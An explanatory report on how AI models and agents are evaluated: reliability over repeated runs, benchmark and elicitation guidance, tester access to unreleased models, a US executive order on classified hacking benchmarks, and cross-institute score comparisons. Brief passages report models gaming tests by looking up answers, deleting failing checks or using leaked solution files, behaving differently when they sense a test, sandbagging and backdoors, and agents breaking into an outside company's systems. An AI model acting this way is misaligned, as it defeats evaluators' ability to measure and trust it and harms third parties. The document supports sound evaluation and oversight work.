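| Agent | Average success | At least one success in five runs | Success in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same 10 tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fails any task one time in ten, at random | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |

A company could still use an agent that always fails the same ten kinds of task by giving those tasks to a human. It could not do this with an agent that fails at random, because nobody would know which tasks to reassign. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this argument to urge NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, because the draft guidance treated the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

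The comment draws on *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), a study by the same group that distinguishes three kinds of consistency. An agent has outcome consistency if it always succeeds or always fails at a given task, trajectory consistency if it takes similar steps each time, and resource consistency if it uses similar amounts of computing and money. Trajectory consistency would matter to an auditor because an agent that does the job differently every time is hard to check against a written procedure.

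The group tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs per task. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only marginally. The reliability measure combined consistency, robustness to changed conditions and the ability to predict failures. The researchers call the findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and models from 2026 may do better. Some answer keys were wrong on a benchmark that simulates customer service, so agents that were confident and right looked overconfident. When the researchers used only verified tasks, almost every agent's predictability score improved.

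Five runs will usually expose an erratic agent, since one that works only 55% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all five. Certifying a dependable agent takes many more runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of runs, a laboratory needs about 300 runs without a failure.

### From a purpose to a score

The most developed official guidance on such tests comes from NIST and the Network. NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft's three parts cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. In February the Network published principles its members had agreed on. Its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, followed in July, when members met in Seoul. It builds on the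 NIST draft and is written for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. Both documents cover automated evaluations, in which software or a judge model marks the answers.

Suppose a retailer asks a laboratory which of several models should calculate its refunds. The laboratory first specifies the *objective*, the decision that the result will inform, because it affects every later choice. The Network gives the example of a tool that screens job applicants. One employer might mainly want to avoid missing strong candidates and another to filter out unqualified ones, so they would need different scores.

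Next the laboratory defines the *construct*, the ability the test is meant to measure. Here it might be "works out the correct refund from an order and a written returns policy". This involves reading and arithmetic, and the Network advises evaluators to measure such components separately, so that one does not distort the score for the other. The definition should also state what it excludes, such as refunds in foreign currencies.

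The laboratory then looks for a *benchmark*. It could use a well-known set of school mathematics problems, but the result would have poor construct validity, meaning the test would not measure what the laboratory claims it does. A model could be excellent at arithmetic and still miss the clause in the policy that excludes opened software. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on US CAISI's blog, describes a similar gap between claims about "mathematical reasoning" and the accuracy on mathematics problems that benchmarks record. The Network advises evaluators to read some of the test items themselves where they can. They should also check that the items are neither too easy nor too hard, and find out how well humans do, since a score of 10% might be strong or poor.

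The *protocol* specifies how the laboratory presents the items to each model and scores the output. The Network wants the protocol to allow fair comparison, resemble real use and control costs. To resemble real use, a test might give the models customers' own emails, with their spelling mistakes, instead of neatly written problems.

*Elicitation* means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the test shows what the model is able to do. A model may fail because it misunderstood the instructions, or because a setting limited how long it could reason. But evaluators who keep adjusting the prompt may end up with one that works only on these test items. The Network therefore recommends splitting the items into three separate sets: two to five to explore by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final test. It calls failure to separate tuning from testing one of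 the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

This protection makes the reported results less precise. With 200 items, a laboratory might explore with 4, tune with 147 and report results on 49. If a model got 70% of those 49 right, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, too wide to distinguish it from most of its rivals. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large collection of items needs a smaller share for tuning.

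Evaluators write the test's *code* in interchangeable parts and number each version, so that they can trace a score to the exact test that produced it. They begin with small runs to catch mistakes before paying for a full one. The Network tells them to keep complete *logs* of the model's inputs and outputs, and to record the model's version, all the settings and the company that hosted it. The host matters because companies may run the same model with different limits or in a compressed form, and some of these changes make it less capable. Setting the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero does not remove all variation between runs.

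*Debugging* continues throughout testing. Models sometimes cheat by looking up answers online, deleting checks that their code fails, or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Evaluators can cut off internet access and search the logs for signs of cheating. They also have to watch for models that behave differently because something in the prompt suggests a test. Some models write that they may be in a test, and evaluators should report this, but other models may detect the test without mentioning it.

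The final score needs a statement of uncertainty, and the amount of uncertainty depends on what the score is claimed to measure. A model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions is easier to estimate precisely than its accuracy on all similar questions, which is usually what a buyer cares about. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes the two and applies its statistical method to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. In many cases, the method estimated the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

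### The same prompt or the best prompt

Elicitation conflicts with treating every model alike. Suppose a laboratory gives two models the same prompt and the same limit on answer length. One reasons at length, reaches the limit and scores 50%, but would have scored 80% with a higher limit. If the laboratory raises the limit for that model only, the other model's developer may complain that its model did not get the same help.

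The Network resolves part of this conflict by separating how answers are marked from how they are produced. The marking should be the same for every model. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on what the evaluators want to learn. A retailer that plans to use one standard prompt with whichever model it buys should test every model it is considering with that prompt. An institute that wants to know whether a model could help a hacker should look for the best prompt for each model, because a hacker would do the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members had already agreed in February that the objective should determine whether to measure best-case performance or performance in expected use.

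Tuning each model separately makes the result depend on the tester. A model that two engineers have tuned for a month will probably look more capable than one they tried for an afternoon. The Network asks evaluators to document every change, the reason for it and its effect, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. Partners could also give every model the same hours of tuning and the same computing budget, while letting the prompts differ. They could report two scores for each model, one with the common prompt and one with its tuned prompt. A large difference would show buyers that the model needs careful setting up.

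### What the Network's document leaves out

The document explains how to run a test that already exists, mostly to measure a model's capabilities. Most claims that a customer would want to see on a certificate need something else:

| Left out | What it would tell a certifier | A claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic tests | Whether an agent completes long tasks with tools | "This agent processes refunds correctly." |
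| Red-teaming | Whether people who try to break the safeguards succeed | "This agent resists hidden instructions." |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to do something that it is able to do | "This assistant does not mislead customers." |
| Human uplift studies | How much better people perform with the AI than with, say, an internet search | "This model gives little help to a would-be poisoner." |
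| Expert capability assessment | Whether the AI can do specialised work at a professional level | "This tool drafts contracts as well as a lawyer." |
| Interpretation of results | What a score means for the decision at hand | All of the above |

The Network also leaves out the design of new tests and "open-world" evaluations, an emerging method. This scope is reasonable for a first document, since new third-party evaluators will probably begin with automated tests. But a laboratory could follow the whole document and still have no evidence for any of the claims in the table. The lack of guidance on interpreting results is the most serious gap for certification, because a certifier has to decide whether a score meets a requirement.

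Other guidance fills some of the gaps. The third part of NIST's draft covers how to analyze results and qualify the claims drawn from them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft guidance on uplift that is now open for comment ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which NIST now writes instead of "AI"). The Network plans to give particular attention to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). For now, it refers people who test agents to other publications, including METR's example protocol and the study by Rabanser and colleagues.

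### Shared software and a shared benchmark

Partners do not have to write all their test software. The AI Security Institute publishes a free framework called Inspect, and the AI Verify Foundation publishes one called Moonshot. An evaluator chooses the test items, how to put them to the model and how to score the answers. The software then sends the items to the model, handles errors and logs the results. Both frameworks include many public benchmarks. NCS's *How to evaluate AI systems* notes that Moonshot also has red-teaming tools. These can help with some tests that the Network's document leaves out.

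Common software makes it easier for one laboratory to repeat another's test, because the second laboratory can run the same code instead of reconstructing the test from a written description. But the laboratories still have to agree on the protocol. Two laboratories that run the same benchmark in Inspect will get different scores if one lets the model reason for longer.

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, settles more of these choices in advance. Version 1.0 tests how chatbots respond to prompts in twelve categories of hazard:

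- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation;
- weapons that kill indiscriminately, and suicide and self-harm;
- hate, defamation, invasion of privacy and violation of intellectual property;
- sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as health or law.

Judge models classify each response by whether it breaks the rules for its category. MLCommons then turns the share of bad responses into one of five grades. For the top grade, "Excellent", a system must give bad responses to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The other grades depend on how that share compares with a reference score from small models that anyone can download. A system is "Very Good" if its share is less than half the reference, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference, "Fair" if it is up to three times the reference, and "Poor" if it is higher.

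Buyers can understand five grades more easily than a table of percentages, and the grades let them compare products from different companies. But "Good" only means a chatbot does about as well as the reference models, which may not be good enough for a service used by children. In a test of 12,000 prompts, a system could give 11 bad responses and still be "Excellent". The prompts are also single messages to a chatbot, so the grade gives no information about an agent that reads email and issues refunds. Version 1.1 added French but did not extend the test to agents.

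### Testing the whole system

The retailer's customers will use a refund agent that looks up orders, reads the returns policy and makes payments. Each of these functions can fail even if the model is excellent, and a test of the model alone would miss such failures. For example, the agent might retrieve last year's policy and apply it correctly, or a filter might mistake a complaint about a kitchen knife for a threat and block it.

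The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to build realistic test environments, collect test data that represents the system's actual users, and measure both the result and how the system reaches it. For example, an agent that pays the right refund without checking the customer's identity has reached the right result through a dangerous procedure. For scoring, the institute combines fixed rules, judge models and human reviewers. In the refund test, a rule could check the amount, a judge model could check the tone of the reply, and a person could review disputed cases.

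Singapore has also tried this kind of testing with real products. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. One firm, Guardrails AI, simulated many conversations with Changi Airport's virtual assistant to check for invented facts, toxic content and unnecessary refusals. Another, Resaro, took 100 typical queries from Tookitaki, which sells software for detecting money laundering, and introduced missing values, wrong numbers and faulty logic to see how the system responded.

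The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants usually wrote test sets for their particular use. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to test content safety in products for the public. A test that closely fits one system can be used to compare fewer systems, which is a problem for partners who want a shared test. Changi's test, for example, suits an airport assistant, but its results cannot be compared with those of a hospital's chatbot.

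One solution is to share the method of building a test instead of the test items. IMDA, the Singapore government agency that set up the foundation, takes this approach in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, a set of voluntary guidelines. NIST's draft framework for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), has a similar aim. Its four-stage method starts from an organisation's own objectives and ends with a set of test events designed for its system. Two hospitals that followed it would still get different tests, but an auditor could check that both had followed the same steps.

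Some behaviour appears only when people use a system in their own way. NIST's ARIA programme therefore combines tests of the model with red-teaming and field trials, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Field trials are the most realistic but the hardest for a second laboratory to repeat, because participants will not ask the same questions twice.

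### Leaked and worn-out questions

A fixed set of questions gets less useful over time. Once the questions are public, they can end up in training data, and a new model may then remember the answers instead of working them out. Models with internet access can also look up the answers during the test. Hugging Face (2025) told NIST that about 3% of benchmark questions could be retrieved from public sources, and that performance fell by 15% when researchers removed this leakage. The 15% presumably applies only to the leaked questions, since removing 3% of the questions could hardly lower an overall score by that much.

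A test can also stop being useful even if its questions never leak. When the best models all score close to 100%, the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer shows which of them is better. On a test with 200 questions, models that score 97% and 98% differ by two answers, which could easily be chance. The few questions that every model gets wrong may have errors in the answer key.

Test designers can respond by keeping the questions private. MLCommons gives developers a practice set of prompts for AILuminate and holds back about 12,000 others for the official test. In the summer of 2026, NIST started a programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, that tests models on data their developers have never seen. According to Bordoloi (2026), it begins with models that analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and outside organisations can contribute their own confidential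 datasets.

Private questions can still leak during a test. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and may keep a copy. The laboratory could require the developer to delete the records, but would have trouble confirming that it did. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding mistakes, such as the wrong answer keys that distorted the reliability scores. Letting an independent reviewer inspect the private questions and publishing a sample of them would partly address this.

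Partners can also replace the questions regularly, but then they no longer know whether a higher score means a better model or an easier test. School examiners often solve this problem by repeating some old questions in each new paper. AI evaluators could keep 50 secret questions from last year's test, mix them with 150 new ones, and run last year's models again. If those models scored the same as before on the old questions but much higher on the new questions than they had on the dropped ones, the new questions would be easier, and the partners could adjust the scores. This works only as long as the 50 old questions stay secret and someone can still run last year's models.

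## How testers get access to unreleased models

For most frontier models, only the developer can run retired or unreleased versions. A laboratory that wants to find a danger before the public does has to persuade the developer to give it early access. The two then have to agree on how much access the laboratory gets and for how long.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. They found that outside evaluators often get little of each.

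### What each kind of access can show

When a laboratory tests whether an unreleased model could help someone break into a company's network, the claims it can make depend on what the developer let it use.

| What the tester gets | What the tester can do | A claim this can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public product, after release | Send requests, as any customer can | "Few of our 500 attacks got past the filters." | What the model could do without the filters |
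| An early version without safeguards | Send requests that the model no longer refuses | "The model solved 40% of these hacking tasks." | Whether retraining would raise the score |
| A deeper interface, with internal settings | See the probability of each answer; retrain the model on chosen examples | "Retraining raised the score only to 45%." | Whether the model is hiding an ability |
| The weights, or an interface that exposes everything inside the model | Read and alter the model's internal calculations | "We looked inside the model for signs of deliberate underperformance and found none." | What the developer trained it on |
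| Training records | Check what the developer put in and filtered out | "Our test questions were not in the training data." | What the model can do, which still takes a test |

Testers who can only send inputs and read outputs have "black-box" access. Even this can be quite informative if the developer provides a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse requests. The model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) can also help, if the developer shows it unedited. Public products limit how many requests a customer may send, so a tester using one may not collect enough answers for a reliable score.

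One advantage of the deeper interface in the third row, called "grey-box" access, is that testers can need fewer requests to estimate how often a model gives a particular answer. Suppose a model answers "yes" 30% of the time when someone asks whether it would delete a company's security logs. A black-box tester who asks 100 times gets an estimate with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If the interface shows the probability of each possible next word, the tester can read off the 30% after a single request. This is why Charnock and colleagues think deeper access can partly make up for a short test.

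Grey-box testers may also retrain the model. This matters most when the developer will publish the weights or sell retraining as a service, because outsiders could then retrain it too.

"White-box" access lets testers see and change everything inside the model. It is the best way to look for a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box methods, which rely on questioning the model, were unreliable for finding backdoors. Researchers have since used white-box access to find harmful behaviour that questioning alone had missed in models that anyone can download. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not used white-box access to test the leading companies' closed models, according to Charnock and colleagues.

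Developers can give testers white-box access without handing over a copy of the weights. Under "structured access", which Shevlane proposed in 2022, the model stays on the developer's servers and the tester works through a controlled interface.

Training records are the scarcest form of access. No frontier developer appears to have told evaluators much more than which topics and sources it excluded from training, which dangerous topics it left in, and which subjects its safety training covered. Financial auditors, by contrast, expect to see a company's ledgers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026) makes the same comparison and finds that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or consumer products.

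The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from 2025, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that is. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- Level 1 is black-box access with basic information, for minor updates and low-risk models.
- Level 2 adds grey-box access and more detail about the developer's own tests, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors.
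- Level 3 adds white-box access and full internal reports, for the largest jumps in capability or when the decision to release depends on the result.

They consider Level 2 within reach for frontier companies today. But the scheme is partly circular, because the developer has to know how capable its new model is to choose a level, and the test is supposed to establish that. In practice, the developer's internal tests would determine how closely outsiders may examine the model.

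### One test, from notice to release

Developers report outside tests inconsistently, so reconstructing the full sequence requires reports on more than one model. The most useful cases are Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (summer 2026).

Testers first need notice that a model is coming, so they can reserve staff and computing power and write new tests if the model can do something its predecessors could not. OpenAI told the US government about its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before it launched the model in any form.

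The two sides then agree on confidentiality, usually in a non-disclosure agreement. They also need rules of engagement, which state what the testers may attack and how. Negotiating these terms again for every model takes time away from testing. AEF-1, a published standard that lists minimum conditions for outside evaluations, could shorten the negotiations.

Testers usually get access through an account on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues cite Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card (the report a developer publishes about a new model) as an example of black-box access before release. Some developers also provide checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different points in training. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so the version customers get may differ from the one the laboratory tested. A careful laboratory would repeat some of its tests on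 the final version.

The evaluation group Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European code considers at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, appropriate for most evaluations. The institute estimates that a week is barely enough for a quick automated check. Evaluators with one to three weeks mostly rely on tests they already have, and they usually don't have time to rerun the ones that fail.

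Support from the developer can make a short test more productive. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards to attack, along with descriptions of how the safeguards work, lists of known weaknesses, and the scores their filters assigned to individual messages. Without this help, the testers would have spent much of their time rediscovering what the developers already knew. Developers sometimes provide less support. When the evaluation group METR tested an OpenAI model, OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but METR did not get to check this.

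The testers then report back, and the developer may fix the problems they found, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent. Not every finding leads to a fix. Apollo observed low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but worried that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Charnock and colleagues say that records of the developer's internal tests might help to settle such a question.

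The developer normally decides whether to release a model, but the government also influenced the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI opened the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), and OpenAI launched the model on 9 July.

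### What Executive Order 14409 provides

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on early access to unreleased models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the defence department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up two things. The defence department was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

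The departments first had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, which could refer to setting the threshold or to deciding whether a particular model reaches it.

They also had to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can:

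- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does, so officials could have access well over a month before ordinary customers. Thirty days include 20 to 22 working days, about the number the European code recommends. But the order's figure is a maximum, while the code's is a minimum, so a developer that offered the government three days would still be within the order's terms. The order also does not specify how deep the access should be or whether the developer should remove the safeguards.

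Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered, though US CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as continuing a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warns that because the criteria are classified, developers may not know beforehand whether a model meets them. They can ask, though doing so already begins their participation.

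The order states that Section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is that on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks later. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The timing alone cannot show why OpenAI agreed, but any developer deciding whether to volunteer would have had Anthropic's experience in mind.

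### The framework that the White House kept private

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the framework. It did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when testing would start, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). It also had not identified the models likely to be covered, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

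The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes. Policymakers had therefore expected to read the framework. According to The Next Web, an official told reporters that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

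*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only companies that take part would see the details. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that the participants discussed open-source models, and that nobody outside knew whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. If the framework restricts whom a developer may show a covered model to, it could conflict with the British institute's memorandum with Google DeepMind, which provides "priority" access to the company's models.

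The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders still did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

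### Who checks the NSA?

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy non-profit, published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu for changing the scheme. The proposal objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that no outside body checks its work. The NSA might mistakenly designate a harmless model, which would delay its release needlessly, or miss a dangerous one, which would then reach the public without extra safeguards.

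Developers also have less reason to volunteer for a test they cannot examine. If one company's model is designated and a rival's is not, neither company can tell whether the NSA treated them alike.

The proposal's other complaint is that the order contains no criteria for who qualifies as a trusted partner. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a bank or a power company, and to any security firm that sells protection to them. Officials could favour firms they already know, and a small water company might need the model most but have the fewest contacts in Washington. The Federation points to CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative of 2021. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told the agency to explain how others could join.

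As a remedy for the first problem, the Federation would have outside assessors run the tests. It suggests federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute are two of them. The test would go through five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order develop the classified benchmarks.
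2. A developer volunteers a model, the defence department assigns it to a centre, and the developer gives the centre access under confidentiality terms.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated, secure computing environment and keeps complete logs.
4. It sends the government a classified report that gives one of three results for each standard: "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold".
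5. The director of the NSA reads the report and decides.

The Federation modelled this on FedRAMP, under which independent assessors examine cloud services and federal officials then decide whether to accept the risk. The Federation estimates the cost at roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, or less for a one-year pilot. The lowest of these figures is twice US CAISI's annual funding.

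These centres would be independent of AI developers, who do not fund them, but less independent of the government, because their sponsor is the defence department, which includes the NSA. A centre would probably catch technical mistakes, but it might hesitate to tell its sponsor that the benchmark itself was poor. Even so, a written report would make it harder for the director to designate a model, or decline to designate one, without a technical reason.

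The Federation wants NIST to publish criteria for the trusted partners after a public comment period. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, such as whether it runs critical infrastructure.

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Published tasks would end up in training data, and tasks built on real, unrepaired software flaws would show criminals where to attack. If the threshold were public, a developer could adjust a model to score just below it. Campus Technology also suggests that some of the secrecy may be unavoidable. These reasons don't apply to the criteria for trusted partners or the rules for protecting a developer's model. Chris McGuire, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Forlini. The government could publish those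 criteria and rules and still keep every test question classified, which is roughly what the Federation proposes.

### What developers fear, and what can protect them

A developer that gives testers access to an unreleased model takes several risks. A tester might leak a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards, or use a helpful-only version to attack someone. Deeper access also exposes trade secrets. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers can work out details of its size and design. Evaluators who work for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

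Charnock and colleagues think AI developers can borrow solutions from other industries that have faced similar problems. A developer can give each tester a temporary account that expires on an agreed date, restrict it to what the tester's job requires, and log everything the tester does. It can keep the most sensitive documents in a reading room on its own premises, where staff escort visitors. It can also split the work so that no one tester sees everything, which limits the damage from a single leak.

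All of this takes up the time of the developer's staff, who are busiest just before a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate the test, as companies in other industries do. Delay is harder to avoid. Twenty business days is a long time for a company that expects a rival to release a better model next week. A developer loses less time if it finishes its own preparations during the test instead of waiting for the results.

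In ordinary outside tests, the model usually stays on the developer's servers and testers send their questions there. For classified tests, the NSA presumably cannot send secret questions to a commercial data centre, so the model may have to go to a secure government facility. The developer would then depend on the government to keep its weights safe. A secure enclave could help by running an agreed calculation on the model and the questions on protected hardware, without showing either side the other's secrets. Enclaves are still awkward to use because everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and such tools probably need to become more efficient before they can handle large models reliably.

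The executive order promises "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, but states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer whose secrets leaked from a federal laboratory would therefore need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) expects participants to gain credibility and perhaps access to trusted channels for deploying their models, but advises companies to examine the confidentiality and intellectual-property terms carefully before joining.

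### Protection for good-faith testers

Testers also face legal risks, because testing a system's security often looks like attacking it. Section 4 of the Federal Register text directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer "without authorization". It contains no exception for good-faith testers.

An invited tester's best protection is written permission. The rules of engagement should name the systems, accounts, methods and dates that the developer allows, so that nobody can later call the test unauthorised. But a developer can give permission only for its own computers. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a letter from OpenAI could not have authorised it, because Hugging Face had not agreed to any test. Ropes & Gray describe liability for what AI agents do without authorisation as an area of growing concern,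 though they note that the Supreme Court has read the main computer-crime statute narrowly. Until the law is clearer, a laboratory that tests hacking agents would be wise to cut them off from the internet and to have the developer agree in advance to cover claims from third parties.

People who test a released model without an invitation run a greater risk that the developer will close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, or sue them. The developer can remove both risks by publishing a safe harbour, a promise not to act against anyone who tests in good faith, follows stated rules and reports what they find. A company's promise would not bind prosecutors, so full protection would require a change in the law or in prosecution policy. Even with a safe harbour, testers would still have access only to the public product, after release, with all of its filters on.

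## What joint testing exercises have found

In joint testing exercises, government institutes have mostly used models that anyone can download, so they don't have to negotiate access. These models were already ageing when the results appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The scores are better evidence about testing itself, because when institutes ask the same model the same questions and get different scores, they can look for the reason.

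Most of this work has taken place in the Network. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members confirmed its present name and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US institute helped lead the first joint exercise but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. In February 2026, NIST said that US CAISI would keep using the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

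### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise. Experts from the three institutes met weekly and used two testing frameworks, Inspect and Moonshot, to learn how well the frameworks worked together.

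All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. A model that always answers will make things up on those questions. Both tests were probably too easy to distinguish between the best models of the time, but the institutes mainly wanted practice.

| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt on SQuAD 2.0 |
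|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one, although all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the US had used the same examples. The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in output limits and in how their software extracted the final answer. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

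The correction was sensible, but laboratories that can see one another's scores will look for a bug when a score is out of line and may stop once the scores match, even if another bug remains. The Network suggested that institutes register their methods before testing. Institutes could also submit their scores before seeing anyone else's.

On SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts to see how much prompting affected the results. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and got an F1 score 9.4 points higher than the British team's. F1 gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one. The British score roughly measures how the model performs with a plain request, and the American score how it performs after some expert effort.

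### How to tell whether two laboratories disagree

Two laboratories will almost never get exactly the same score, so they need a way to tell an ordinary difference from a worrying one. Laboratories in other fields have one, and many must use it regularly in proficiency tests to keep their accreditation. If the laboratories' results are x₁ and x₂, they calculate

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

U₁ and U₂ are the expanded uncertainties, margins wide enough to contain the true value about 95% of the time. Each is normally twice the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. If E is between −1 and 1, the stated uncertainties can explain the difference. Outside that range, at least one laboratory has probably made a mistake, left a source of error out of its stated uncertainty, or measured something different from the other.

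The American and British GSM8K scores differ by 1.6 points, but the institutes did not state what their ± figures meant, so it is unclear whether the results disagree. If 0.5 and 0.6 are expanded uncertainties, E is 1.6/√(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 2.0, which indicates a clear disagreement. If they are standard errors, they must be doubled first, which lowers E to about 1.0, a borderline result.

The institutes very probably reported standard errors. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The public GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so the standard error is 0.6 points for a score of 94.8% and 0.5 points for 96.4%, exactly as published.

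Even then, the formula assumes that the two laboratories' errors are independent, but the institutes used the same questions. If the test contains many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. E therefore tends to understate a disagreement between laboratories that use the same questions.

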